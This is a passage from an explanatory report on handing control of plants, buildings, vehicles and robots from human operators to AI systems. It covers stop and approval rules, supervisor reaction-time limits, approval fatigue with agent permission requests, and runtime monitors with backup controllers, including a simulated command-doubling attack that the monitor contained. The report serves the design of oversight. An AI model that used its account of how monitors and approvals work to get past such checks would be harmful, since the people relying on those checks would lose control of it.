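The AI ran the column for 35 days in the first continuous test, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Operators never took over, and the column made no product outside its specification. Over the following year, outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, and the AI used about 40 per cent less steam than manual control. According to a footnote in the announcement by Yokogawa (2023), the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure does not describe the whole plant's consumption. None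 of these accounts gives a separate saving for the six months of typed-in settings, so they cannot show how much of the 40 per cent came from better settings, which operators could also have chosen on the AI's advice, and how much came from letting the AI act.

ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023. By September 2026 it had been in routine production for more than four years without model-related problems, according to Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the company. It is unclear how much of that time a single model was in use. In 2023 Yokogawa said one benefit was that the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. But its customer story, *"A world's first" is now routine*, describes a new version that began operating in April 2022, after the shutdown.

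All the figures for this column come from ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa. A different system has run a butadiene extraction unit at ENEOS's Kawasaki refinery since January 2023. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023), which comes from that system's developers, also reports better results than manual operation.

### Errors that reach the equipment first

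While operators enter the system's recommended settings by hand, they can refuse any that look absurd. Once the system controls the equipment directly, people learn that a valve has moved only afterward, from its effects or from the log.

Luo and colleagues encountered sensors that were stuck on one value, jumped suddenly or gave physically impossible readings. Their software detected many of these faults automatically, but the team found others only by watching the AI's performance closely or because the building's controls had already taken the AI out of service. A check against fixed limits cannot catch every resulting error, because a setting can be within the permitted range and still be wrong for the conditions. With a five-minute cycle, one faulty sensor can produce 96 wrong commands in an eight-hour shift.

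The handover also removes operators' mistakes, which is an improvement where they overrode more good recommendations than bad ones. But a wrong command that an operator would have caught on a screen now has physical consequences until someone notices it.

### When the system's own actions become its data

A controller that learns from a plant's records also helps to create those records. This can hide the effects of its own choices. Suppose a building's energy use *E* depends on the outdoor temperature *w* and the fan speed *u*:

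*E* = *aw* + *bu*

If the controller always sets the fan in proportion to the temperature, so that *u* = *kw*, the records contain only

*E* = (*a* + *bk*)*w*

The data then determine only the sum *a* + *bk*, not *a* and *b* separately. With *k* = 1, the true values *a* = 2 and *b* = 3 fit the records exactly as well as *a* = 5 and *b* = 0. A model with the second pair will predict that changing the fan speed makes no difference. More records of the same kind will not correct this error, so someone, or the controller itself, has to vary the fan speed independently of the temperature.

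Luo and colleagues ran into this problem with records from the old rule-based controller, which had made many of the same choices throughout. Their model predicted energy use well, but its predictions often didn't depend on the settings, so it was useless for choosing between them. As part of their solution, they trained the model only on data from periods when the AI was in control, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller. The AI also used 5 per cent of its decisions to try a promising action whose result was uncertain, so a building owner who accepts such a system is agreeing to small experiments on working equipment.

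In a test at a Google data centre, a model trained on deliberate experiments ran the cooling more cheaply than two models trained without them. Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, trained three models to control fans and water valves on a server floor and ran each for about a day. The first learned from three hours of deliberate random variation within safe limits. The second learned from a week of the old controllers' records, 56 times as much data. The third learned from three hours in which the controller always chose what its current model rated best. The average costs of power and water, in the researchers' units, were 110.2, 117.9 and 140.4 respectively. Under comparable water temperatures and server loads, the third model cost between 18 and 31 per cent more to run than the first. These were one-day tests on a single floor, but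 the ranking was the same in all four combinations of conditions.

Continued training also changes a system after people have approved it. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day on all the data collected so far, so the model an operator had judged satisfactory on Monday was no longer running on Friday. They decided whether to deploy a new version mainly by using automated tests of relationships that engineers expected, such as that running too many chillers at low demand wastes energy.

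An organisation can also lose its basis for comparison after the handover. Once operators stop setting the valves at Yokkaichi, there are no new records of manual control, so the baseline for the 40 per cent saving gets older each year. Switching between controllers on alternate days, as in the two Trane trials, keeps the comparison current, but the owner must then run the less efficient controller half the time.

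### Goals, limits and the off switch

People still make decisions after the handover, but each decision now governs many actions. Somebody has to state what the system should pursue, what it must never do and when it must stop.

This proved difficult at the Trane sites. The AI had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. Facility managers could easily tell whether a situation broke a rule, but they had never needed to write all their rules down. Some of the written rules conflicted, leaving the AI with no permitted action. Others forbade things the old controller did regularly, and the team relaxed them. The managers would tolerate small violations of some limits on sensor readings, but the researchers found it very hard to get specific penalty values from them, meaning how much energy a given violation was worth.

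At Yokkaichi, the AI keeps the column's liquid within 5 per cent of its target level, and the plant's staff want to narrow this to about 2 per cent. An operator who once chose a valve position 96 times a day can now affect the valves mainly by helping to set tolerances like this one, if she is allowed to.

The rules for switching the AI on and off matter as much as the limits. At the Trane sites, the conventional controller ran the equipment by default, and the AI took over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the conventional controller automatically if the AI broke a constraint by more than the tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. The AI team or Trane could also take control away from the AI if they were uncomfortable with its choices. If they did, someone at Trane had to flip the switch again before the AI could resume.

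Operators who are able to stop an AI system may still be unsure whether they are allowed to. In Yokogawa's customer story, a member of the production team recalls that operators telephoned him several times during the 35-day test at Yokkaichi to ask whether they could stop the AI, although they had the technical means to do so. They were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The deployer can remove doubt about who has the authority by stating beforehand who may stop the system without asking anyone.

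Operators' jobs also change. In Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?*, Axel Lorenz, who heads process automation at Siemens, expects operators to handle more exceptions and supervise more of the plant. They will also have less practice setting valves by hand.

### What a period of human approval can show

Sakura says the six months of entering settings by hand reduced risk and helped operators understand and trust the model. The German chemical company Evonik plans a similar sequence with Siemens. According to Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?*, new functions will first observe or advise, and later move to closed-loop control within defined safety boundaries.

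Such a trial can reveal faulty data connections, recommendations that make no sense and conditions in which the model and experienced staff regularly disagree. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, six months allow about 17,500 comparisons. But most will be made under similar conditions, and the dangerous condition may not occur during the trial. If a condition arises at random, on average once every *T* years, the probability that it never arises in a trial of *t* years is e^(−*t*/*T*), where e is about 2.718.

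| Average frequency of the condition | Absent from a 35-day trial | Absent from a six-month trial | Absent from four years of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a month | 32% | 0.2% | Almost 0% |
| Once a year | 91% | 61% | 2% |
| Once in ten years | 99% | 95% | 67% |

A six-month trial has a 95 per cent chance of missing a once-in-ten-years flood or power failure, and a trial from April to September is certain to miss the winter. Engineers can partly make up for this by replaying past incidents, as the Yokkaichi team did, or by simulating new ones, but a simulation includes only the conditions that somebody thought of and modelled correctly. Lazic and colleagues note that a controller in long use may need further exploration to cope with rare conditions, but they did not study this problem.

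During an approval period, operators also screen the AI's recommendations, but they no longer do so once it acts alone. When operators reject a recommendation, nobody learns what it would have done. When they accept one, they may be right or showing automation bias, so a high acceptance rate is weak evidence that the model is safe. Because operators reject the settings they consider worst, the plant stays in conditions they know. An AI that acts alone can move the plant, through a series of individually reasonable steps, into a state that never occurred during the trial.

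At Yokkaichi the physical actions may have differed too. A member of the plant's staff says that the AI can operate both valves at the same time but a human cannot. If so, operators typing in the AI's settings could not fully reproduce what it would do in the closed loop. Their telephone calls suggest that they could still be surprised by its behaviour after six months of reviewing its advice.

A more cautious handover would therefore keep widening the AI's authority in steps after the loop is closed. For instance, it could allow only small valve movements at first, or return control to people in weather that the trial did not include. Google took this approach by starting with narrow limits that it planned to expand as the technology matured.

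### Organisations that stop at advice or take control back

Many data-centre operators would not go as far as Google. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) asked owners and operators what they would allow an adequately trained AI to do. Of those surveyed, 71 per cent would let it analyse sensor data or rank alarms. Only 31 per cent would let it control equipment, for example by choosing cooling settings within fixed ranges, down from 35 per cent in 2025. Sixteen per cent would let it change how equipment is configured. Earlier Uptime surveys asked a broader question, and the share who would trust AI with operational decisions fell from 76 per cent in 2022 to 58 per cent in 2024 (FOSS Force, 2024).

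Donnellan and colleagues think that reports of AI errors in other business settings have made operators cautious. They also point to a lack of public case studies, which they attribute to experienced organisations keeping their results to themselves for competitive reasons. The survey did not specify a type of AI, so some respondents may have been thinking of chatbots.

In commercial buildings, the obstacles have often been money and patience. Model predictive control is a method in which a program repeatedly forecasts the results of possible settings and applies the best. Henze and colleagues report that Siemens ended its work on the method for such buildings around 2016 and that Johnson Controls dissolved its team around 2019. They believe that few companies have adopted advanced control because nobody has clearly shown that it pays. Installing it on two floors of one office building took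 ten person-months of engineering. A few complaints from occupants or one frustrated operator can end a project despite large savings, and many operators remember earlier vendors who promised to "optimise" their buildings and did not deliver.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California went back to simpler control after a successful trial of a predictive controller. For 31 days, the controller adjusted fan speeds and air temperatures in the rooftop units of an office building. It cut the units' energy use by about 40 per cent and kept the occupants comfortable. The laboratory's facilities engineers then studied what it had done and programmed ordinary schedules that imitate it. These achieve much of the saving with far less complexity, and the engineers can trace a wrong setting to the line in the schedule that produced it. Because the trial took place in mild weather, it offered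 little guidance on what the schedules should do in a heatwave.

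## What a supervisor can notice and stop in time

The operators at Yokkaichi had time to telephone a colleague before deciding whether to stop the AI, because their column had needed a new valve setting only about every 15 minutes. A supervisor of a faster machine may have full authority, good information and a working stop button, and still be too late. She can prevent a harm only if

*n* + *d* + *a* + *l* < *h*

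Here *n* is the time she needs to notice the problem, *d* the time to decide what to do, and *a* the time to act, including the machine's response time. If she works remotely, *l* is the round-trip network delay. *h* is the time from the first sign she could have noticed until the harm occurs.

Suppose the pumping station's model wrongly stops pump 3 in heavy rain, and water enters the basin 0.2 cubic metres per second faster than the other three pumps remove it. If the basin has room for another 240 cubic metres, it will overflow after 20 minutes. The engineer takes three minutes to notice the alarm, five to confirm that the pump works and two to restart it, so she restarts it ten minutes before the basin would overflow. In a cloudburst, the inflow might exceed the outflow by 0.5 cubic metres per second. The basin would then overflow after eight minutes, two minutes before the engineer,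 working at the same speed, could restart the pump.

The same person can therefore supervise effectively on one day and not on another. If she is on call at home, 25 minutes' drive away, she cannot prevent either flood, even though the rota lists her as the station's supervisor.

### Taking over a car

Researchers have measured how long drivers take to respond when a car that drives itself some of the time reaches a limit and needs them to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. On average, drivers braked, steered or pressed a button 2.72 seconds after a warning or a dangerous event on the road.

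At 120 kilometres per hour, a car travels 91 metres in that time. Hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, takes another 69 metres, so the car stops after 160 metres. It covers more than half of that distance before the driver does anything.

Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because the experimenters gave drivers very different amounts of time. The longest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. The mean was 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. People seem to use the time they have, so a driver who takes over slowly may have been able to do it faster. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future research distinguish drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so.

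Drivers who were holding a device such as a phone took 1.33 seconds longer on average to take over, and a car at 120 kilometres per hour travels 44 metres in that time. Drivers were one second faster at their second takeover than at their first. Outside the laboratory, a driver may not have taken over for months, so averages that include repeated attempts could underestimate the time a driver needs. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to warnings that used sound or vibration than to purely visual ones, although only a few studies tested this.

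Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles and compared these results with 1,143 takeovers recorded by four manufacturers, which averaged only 1.14 seconds. Liang and colleagues conclude that takeover times in real cars and simulators can differ substantially, and that designers should be careful about applying simulator results to the road.

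They also warn against designing for the average driver, because some drivers need far longer than the mean to take over. In one experiment they cite, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If individual times follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for data with a long upper tail, a seven-second warning would be too short for about one in 12 of these drivers, and one in 100 would need more than ten seconds.

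Liang and colleagues found that outcomes improve when a warning gives drivers somewhat more time than they need but get worse when it gives them far too much. Drivers may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long each driver will need in a given situation and add a buffer, but they say the idea needs further study.

A car can issue a warning only if its software detects that it has reached a limit. When the software misreads the road, as it did in the driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, there may be no warning. The driver must then notice the problem herself, which she can do only if she is already watching. People in takeover experiments probably watch more closely than commuters do, because they know researchers are studying their driving.

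### Robots and remote staff

A supervisor near a robot may have less than a second to notice a danger, decide what to do and act. An industrial arm moving at 1.5 metres per second will hit a worker's head 60 centimetres away in 0.4 seconds. The shortest average response time in the driving studies was 0.69 seconds, in which the arm would travel more than a metre. Even an alert colleague with her hand on the stop button could not save him, so protection at this speed has to come from automatic stopping. She could still stop a slow cart that is ten metres away and heading for him.

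Remote supervision adds network delay. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven US companies that operate self-driving vehicles about their remote staff. Those that answered gave average one-way delays of between 100 and at least 300 milliseconds, and one company's worst case was 500 milliseconds. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 50 kilometres per hour moves about four metres in that time. According to the report, no research or federal standard has established what delay would make remote *advice* dangerous.

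The delay matters less for advice because the person's thinking usually takes longer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to the robotaxi company's US centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad, or half a second there and back, while Waymo's letter to Senator Markey gives the average time from a car's request to the person's answer as "a matter of seconds". Remote staff therefore cannot prevent a collision that is about to happen, and Waymo leaves braking and evasive action to the car. Its staff answer questions that the cars send, such as how to get around an obstacle, and then wait for the next question from any car rather than watching the cars continuously.

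Most of the seven companies do not let remote staff drive, but Tesla allows it at up to 10 miles per hour. Specially trained Waymo staff can remotely move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 they had done so only in training. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, requires that a truck remain safe if nobody answers its request, for example by pulling off the freeway. Under such a rule, a supervisor no longer has to act in time to prevent a collision, but still has to act in time to prevent problems the vehicle causes by waiting.

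Even a timely answer may be wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. All seven companies had assured Senator Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office argues that the incident casts doubt on this assurance, though one case cannot show how often such failures happen.

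### How many machines one person can serve

One remote worker can serve many machines because each machine needs her only occasionally. Suppose every device runs unattended for a time *U* and then needs a person for a time *I*. While the first device is running, she can attend to *U*/*I* others. The most she can serve is therefore:

number of devices = 1 + *U*/*I*

If each device runs for ten minutes and each intervention takes 30 seconds, one person can serve 21 devices.

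She can reach this upper limit only if the devices take turns perfectly and she never pauses between them. Real requests sometimes coincide. The table shows how long a device waits before she starts on its request. The figures for requests at random times assume that running times and intervention times follow exponential distributions with the same averages as before, ten minutes and 30 seconds respectively.

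| Devices per person | When they need help | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | At random times | 19 seconds | No fixed limit |
| 21 | At random times | 95 seconds | No fixed limit |
| 10 | All at once | 2 minutes 15 seconds | 4 minutes 30 seconds |
| 21 | All at once | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |

When requests arrive at random times, halving the number of devices a person supervises cuts the average wait to about a fifth of what it was. A person with ten devices is idle more than half the time, which looks wasteful on an ordinary day.

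Staffing can't be based on the assumption that devices need help at random times if one event can affect many of them. A storm that makes one pumping station's readings ambiguous will probably do the same at the next 20 stations, and they will all need the engineer in the same ten minutes. The waits then depend on the number of devices and hardly at all on how often each one needs help in normal weather.

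In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per worker. Assuming each answer takes 30 seconds, the formula requires each car to run for at least 21 minutes between requests. Waymo also provided over 400,000 rides a week, or 34 an hour for each worker on duty. At 30 seconds per answer, a worker could handle 120 requests an hour, or about 3.5 per ride.

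Seventy people may therefore be plenty on an average day. Outsiders cannot check this, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their staff intervene. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before a worker answers, and that requests per mile have fallen over time.

Waymo's February figures are also out of date. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that the company had roughly 4,000 cars in October and reportedly wants five times as many by the end of 2027. At February's ratio of workers to cars, 20,000 cars would need about 470 workers on duty at any time. Waymo expects to need proportionally fewer as the software improves, but an average improvement is weak evidence that fewer would be enough in the worst hour of the year.

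### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but in some cases the car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

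According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, some signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests from the cars began to far exceed their usual volume, and answers took longer. Some cars stood at dark intersections until a worker replied. Waymo had begun returning cars to their depots at about 3 p.m. because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5.55 p.m., it suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

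Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that fell under the regulator's definition of a car that cannot proceed without outside help. Over 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo points out that not all of these stops happened at dark signals, and that some were due to congestion or other drivers. The city's transport planning agency, SFCTA, writes of "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled", nearly twice the number of cars Waymo counted in the area. The agency's figure is probably the number of stops, which is higher because one car can stop several times.

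SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The same shortage of staff attention affected Waymo's phone line for emergency services. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, the city's dispatchers called the line 31 times, and emergency personnel once waited on hold for 53 minutes.

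A rough calculation shows why a large staff would not have been enough. If 800 cars had sent a request at the same moment, and 70 workers had done nothing but answer them at 30 seconds per request, the last car would have waited about five and a half minutes. It would then have driven a few blocks to the next dark signal, where it might have sent another request.

Waymo normally describes remote assistance as advice that the car can do without. But at some of the traffic lights that had lost power, the car did not move until a person answered, so the assistance was in effect approval before action. Waiting is a safe default for a car in a parking bay, but a car waiting in a junction during a blackout is a hazard, and *h* is the time until an ambulance needs the lane.

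Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to demand proof that robotaxi companies can handle an earthquake. More staff would shorten the queue, but they would have to be on call for an event that may happen once in several years. An earthquake could also damage the network they work through.

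Waymo chose mainly to reduce the number of requests its cars send. An alert now warns the company when requests about failed signals suddenly increase, and the company can mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer of them. One decision about a region replaces hundreds about single junctions. This should keep traffic moving, but if someone marks the wrong region, or a signal there is still working in one direction, fewer cars will stop to have a person look.

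### Staying alert when nothing happens

The time to notice, *n*, grows when a supervisor has watched an uneventful screen for hours, although the time condition treats it as fixed for each supervisor. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. Supervising reliable automation is a similar task, since there is rarely anything to see.

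Supervisors also lose track of a process when they no longer carry it out themselves. Endsley and Kaber tested this in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Thirty people did a demanding control task in a simulator while the computer handled different combinations of monitoring, generating options, choosing between them and carrying out the choice. The researchers then made the automation fail several times.

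Automating the last function, carrying out the choice, improved performance most, but only while the automation worked. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. Automating the choice between options lowered people's workload and made them more aware of the situation, but improved performance only slightly. For the pumping station, this suggests that an engineer who still operates the breakers may cope better with a failure than one who has only watched them move, even if the model chose the actions in both cases. But the study tested only thirty people on one simulated task, which is weak evidence for how to design a control room.

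Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments in *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation*. As automation took over more of the work, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people became less aware of the situation and performed worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. An organisation makes the same change when it stops using a model for advice and lets it act.

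Jamieson and Skraaning did not find this trade-off when they studied licensed nuclear operators in a realistic plant simulator (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). More automation did not bring the predicted combination of better routine work and worse handling of failures. The researchers question whether results from simpler laboratory tasks apply to complex workplaces.

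The results may disagree because the participants differed. Nuclear operators have years of experience, work in crews and regularly practise failures in simulators, whereas laboratory volunteers learn a task in a few hours and face its failures alone. If this explains the disagreement, the nuclear results are reassuring only for workplaces that train people in the same way. A utility that puts one engineer in charge of 20 automated stations and never lets her rehearse a failure is more like the laboratory. No experiment has settled whether this explanation is right, and a utility would do better to stage failures at its own stations and time the response than to rely on either set of averages.

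### Losing the skill to intervene

An alert supervisor may still have forgotten how to do the job. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for detecting growths in the bowel. Doctors there still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after.

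Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 unaided examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 unaided examinations. If adenomas were equally common among patients in both periods, the doctors now missed about one in five patients whose adenomas they would have found before.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without the AI, so the decline could be due to a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload between the two periods. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that takes years to learn. The doctors may have kept the skill but searched less carefully because they were used to a system that marks growths on the screen. That would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but patients would be no better off in the meantime.

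An operator of industrial equipment may lose more practice than these doctors, who still handled the instrument themselves and examined some patients without AI. Once an AI sets two valves around the clock, an operator may go months without touching either, but she will have to take over when conditions are too unusual for the AI.

A plant could keep its operators in practice by having them set the valves by hand for one shift a month, in calm conditions, and train for rare and dangerous conditions in a simulator. The plant would save less energy during the manual shifts, but they would also keep its records of manual control up to date.

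### Approval fatigue

A deployer can make the system wait for a person's approval instead of relying on her to watch it passively. This gives her something to do, but if requests are frequent, she may start approving them without reading them. This is approval fatigue. It differs from automation bias in that she just wants to dismiss the message and may have no opinion about the advice.

The problem is acute with AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from agents that need confirmation for every action to agents that complete many steps without any. *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Anthropic's programming agent approve 93 per cent of its permission requests.

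That figure alone does not show that users are careless. If only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, perfectly careful users would approve 99.9 per cent. The share of dangerous requests that users refuse would be a useful measure. It corresponds to *c*, the share of errors caught, in the earlier formula. A deployer can estimate it by inserting harmless test requests that a careful person should reject.

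People stop reading requests because it takes a lot of time and rarely catches anything dangerous. Suppose an agent sends 50 requests a day, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. If the user needs 20 seconds to read each one properly, she spends about 17 minutes a day on them. Over 20 working days, she reads for about five and a half hours to catch one dangerous request. She has probably approved hundreds of harmless requests since the last dangerous one, and the next may look much like them.

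Experienced users seem to rely less on approving actions in advance and more on supervision. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let its programming agent run without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among experienced users. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. This can be sensible for programmers, who can usually restore an earlier version of the code, but physical damage such as a flooded cellar can't be undone in the same way.

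Physical systems can produce just as many requests. A Google data centre, for example, had 288 sets of cooling instructions a day. To keep approvals meaningful, a deployer has to require them only for the few actions with the most serious consequences. The pumping station's model might be allowed to change pump speeds by up to 10 per cent on its own, but need the engineer's approval to stop a pump in heavy rain. She would then receive a request only a few times a month and have a reason to read it.

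### Matching the role to the action

Requiring approval before action suits actions that are slow, rare and irreversible. The action must be slow enough that waiting for an answer does no harm, and rare enough that the person still reads the request. The delay is worthwhile when the action is irreversible, because no later correction can undo a mistake. The cars in San Francisco did not meet the first two conditions, because they needed approval in moving traffic and hundreds of them were on the streets at once.

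A veto window suits slower actions that people can reverse. Because the system treats silence as consent, some actions will go ahead without anyone having considered them. If the engineer checks her messages at random times, every ten minutes on average, the probability that she doesn't check them during a window of *w* minutes is e^(−*w*/10). She will miss 37 per cent of ten-minute windows and 5 per cent of 30-minute windows, and even 5 per cent is far too high for an action that nobody can undo.

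Neither arrangement works for actions that must be taken quickly. If the system waits for approval, it acts too late, and if it allows a veto window short enough to be useful, people cannot respond in time. The table applies this to the pumping station.

| Action | Time available | How often | Can people undo it? | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release stormwater into a low-lying park to relieve the basin | An hour or more | Once or twice a year | No | Approval before action |
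| Take a pump out of service for an inspection in dry weather | Several hours | A few times a month | Yes | Veto window |
| Adjust pump speeds to the inflow | Seconds | Thousands of times a day | Usually | Autonomous action within limits that people set beforehand |
| Cut the power when someone reaches into a running pump | A fraction of a second | Very rarely | Yes, by restarting | Automatic stop |

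Some actions can be slower than the equipment allows. If an outlet valve can close in five seconds, the utility can have it close over ten minutes whenever the model gives the command, so that the engineer can reverse the movement while water is still flowing. A longer *h* helps every supervisor, including one who is tired or new to the job. Slowing the action is often cheaper than shortening her reaction time, but it isn't possible for a breaker that must trip at once or a robot arm that has to keep pace with a production line.

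## Safety functions that replace the human check

When a machine acts too fast for anyone to approve or stop the action, a *safety function* has to do the checking. This is a mechanism, separate from the AI, that brings the machine to a safe state when it crosses a limit. A cheap float switch could have kept the town's cellars dry in the cloudburst, when the engineer was two minutes too late. After the model wrongly stopped pump 3, the basin had room for another 240 cubic metres and was filling at 0.5 cubic metres per second. Suppose the switch restarts the pump when only 100 cubic metres of room are left. It trips after 4 minutes 40 seconds and the restart takes two minutes, so the pump is running again 80 seconds before the basin would overflow. The cellars then stay dry if pump 3 can carry the extra inflow.

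The float switch responds only to the water level. It does not model bearings or weather, or evaluate whether the AI was right to stop the pump.

### Between the AI's output and the equipment

The simplest safeguard is a fixed range of allowed settings, though this checks only the command itself. If the station's controller accepts pump speeds only between 40 and 100 per cent, it will refuse a command for 140 per cent from any source.

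A *runtime monitor* also checks the state of the equipment. It is part of the Simplex architecture, which *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes as pairing a high-performing controller that nobody has verified with a simple backup that engineers can verify. When the system approaches an unsafe region, the monitor switches to the backup. The backup can be far less capable than the AI because it only has to keep the system safe, a difference that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats as fundamental. A float switch, for instance, can serve as a backup even though it cannot schedule pumps to save electricity. Google's cooling system combined bounds on commands with conventional rules to fall back on.

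An *interlock* prevents a machine from running while a particular condition holds. Machine Design gives the example of a sensor that keeps a computer-controlled machine tool from operating while its door is open. At the pumping station, a contact on each pump's inspection cover could cut the current when the cover is opened, so software would not have to determine whether a hand is inside. A *protective stop* halts dangerous movement when a device such as a laser scanner detects a person. It differs from an emergency stop, which a person triggers, usually with a red button.

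All of these functions need a defined safe state, which can depend on the hazard. Stopping a pump protects a mechanic's hand but can let the cellars flood. During a storm, the float switch could signal the pump to restart just after the cover contact has stopped it. Somebody has to decide beforehand that the cover contact takes priority and that the pump stays off until the mechanic confirms she has finished.

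The international standard ISO 13849-1, on the safety-related parts of machine controls, requires designers to specify each safety function in writing. According to *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary by the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), the specification must include the event that triggers the function, the reaction, the permitted response time, what happens if the power fails, which function takes priority if two conflict, and the conditions for restarting.

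### One cycle of a runtime monitor

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that researchers in Pisa built for a small rover that a neural network steered along a corridor. The monitor repeats its cycle every 100 milliseconds.

The rover's laser scanner returns up to 300,000 points. The software discards all points higher than the rover, which is half a metre tall, and reduces the rest to three distances: straight ahead, and 45 degrees to either side. The neural network takes these distances and outputs a speed and a rate of turn. Before this command reaches the motors, the monitor compares the distances with three zones around the rover. If there is no obstacle in any zone, the command goes through unchanged. An obstacle in the outer zone limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second, and one in the middle zone limits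 it to 1 metre per second. If an obstacle is in the inner zone, the rover stops, and a person must acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again.

The researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, and the monitor triggered a stop within one cycle. They also simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands. The rover began to weave towards the walls, but the monitor kept slowing it, and it finished the course without a safety stop. The demonstrations used only one 20-metre course, so they show that the mechanism works but not how often it would fail in daily use.

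A monitor has to intervene while the backup can still recover the machine. For a second device, a motorised arm that balances a pole upright, Nesti and colleagues could calculate where that point lies. They described the device's state by a list *x* of two angles and the speeds at which they change, and combined these into one number:

instability index = *x*ᵀ*Px*

The matrix *P* sets how much each angle and speed counts toward the index, which is 0 when the pole is upright and still. The researchers chose *P* so that the backup should be able to recover the pole whenever the index is below 1. When the index reaches 1, the backup takes over, and it returns control to the neural network only when the index falls below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds stops the controllers from switching back and forth.

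The researchers acknowledge that, under this rule, a bad command could carry the pole past the point of recovery between two checks. The monitor should therefore test a prediction of the next state, but they left this out because their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious and the problem never occurred in their experiments. This omission is reasonable for a pole on a laboratory bench but would be harder to defend for a machine that can injure someone. The rover has a top speed of about 3 metres per second, so it can travel 30 centimetres between two checks.

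Caution also restricts the AI, which may act only where engineers can show that the backup would recover. If they can show this for only half of the recoverable states, the AI loses the use of the other half. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to restore some of this lost freedom for mobile robots. Their system chooses between several backup controllers during operation to fit the permitted region to the situation. It kept the robot safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

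### Stopping a robot at walking speed

A warehouse robot that detects a person in its path keeps rolling while its scanner, controller and brakes respond, and then slows down. At speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and braking *b*, it needs:

stopping distance = *vt* + *v*²/(2*b*)

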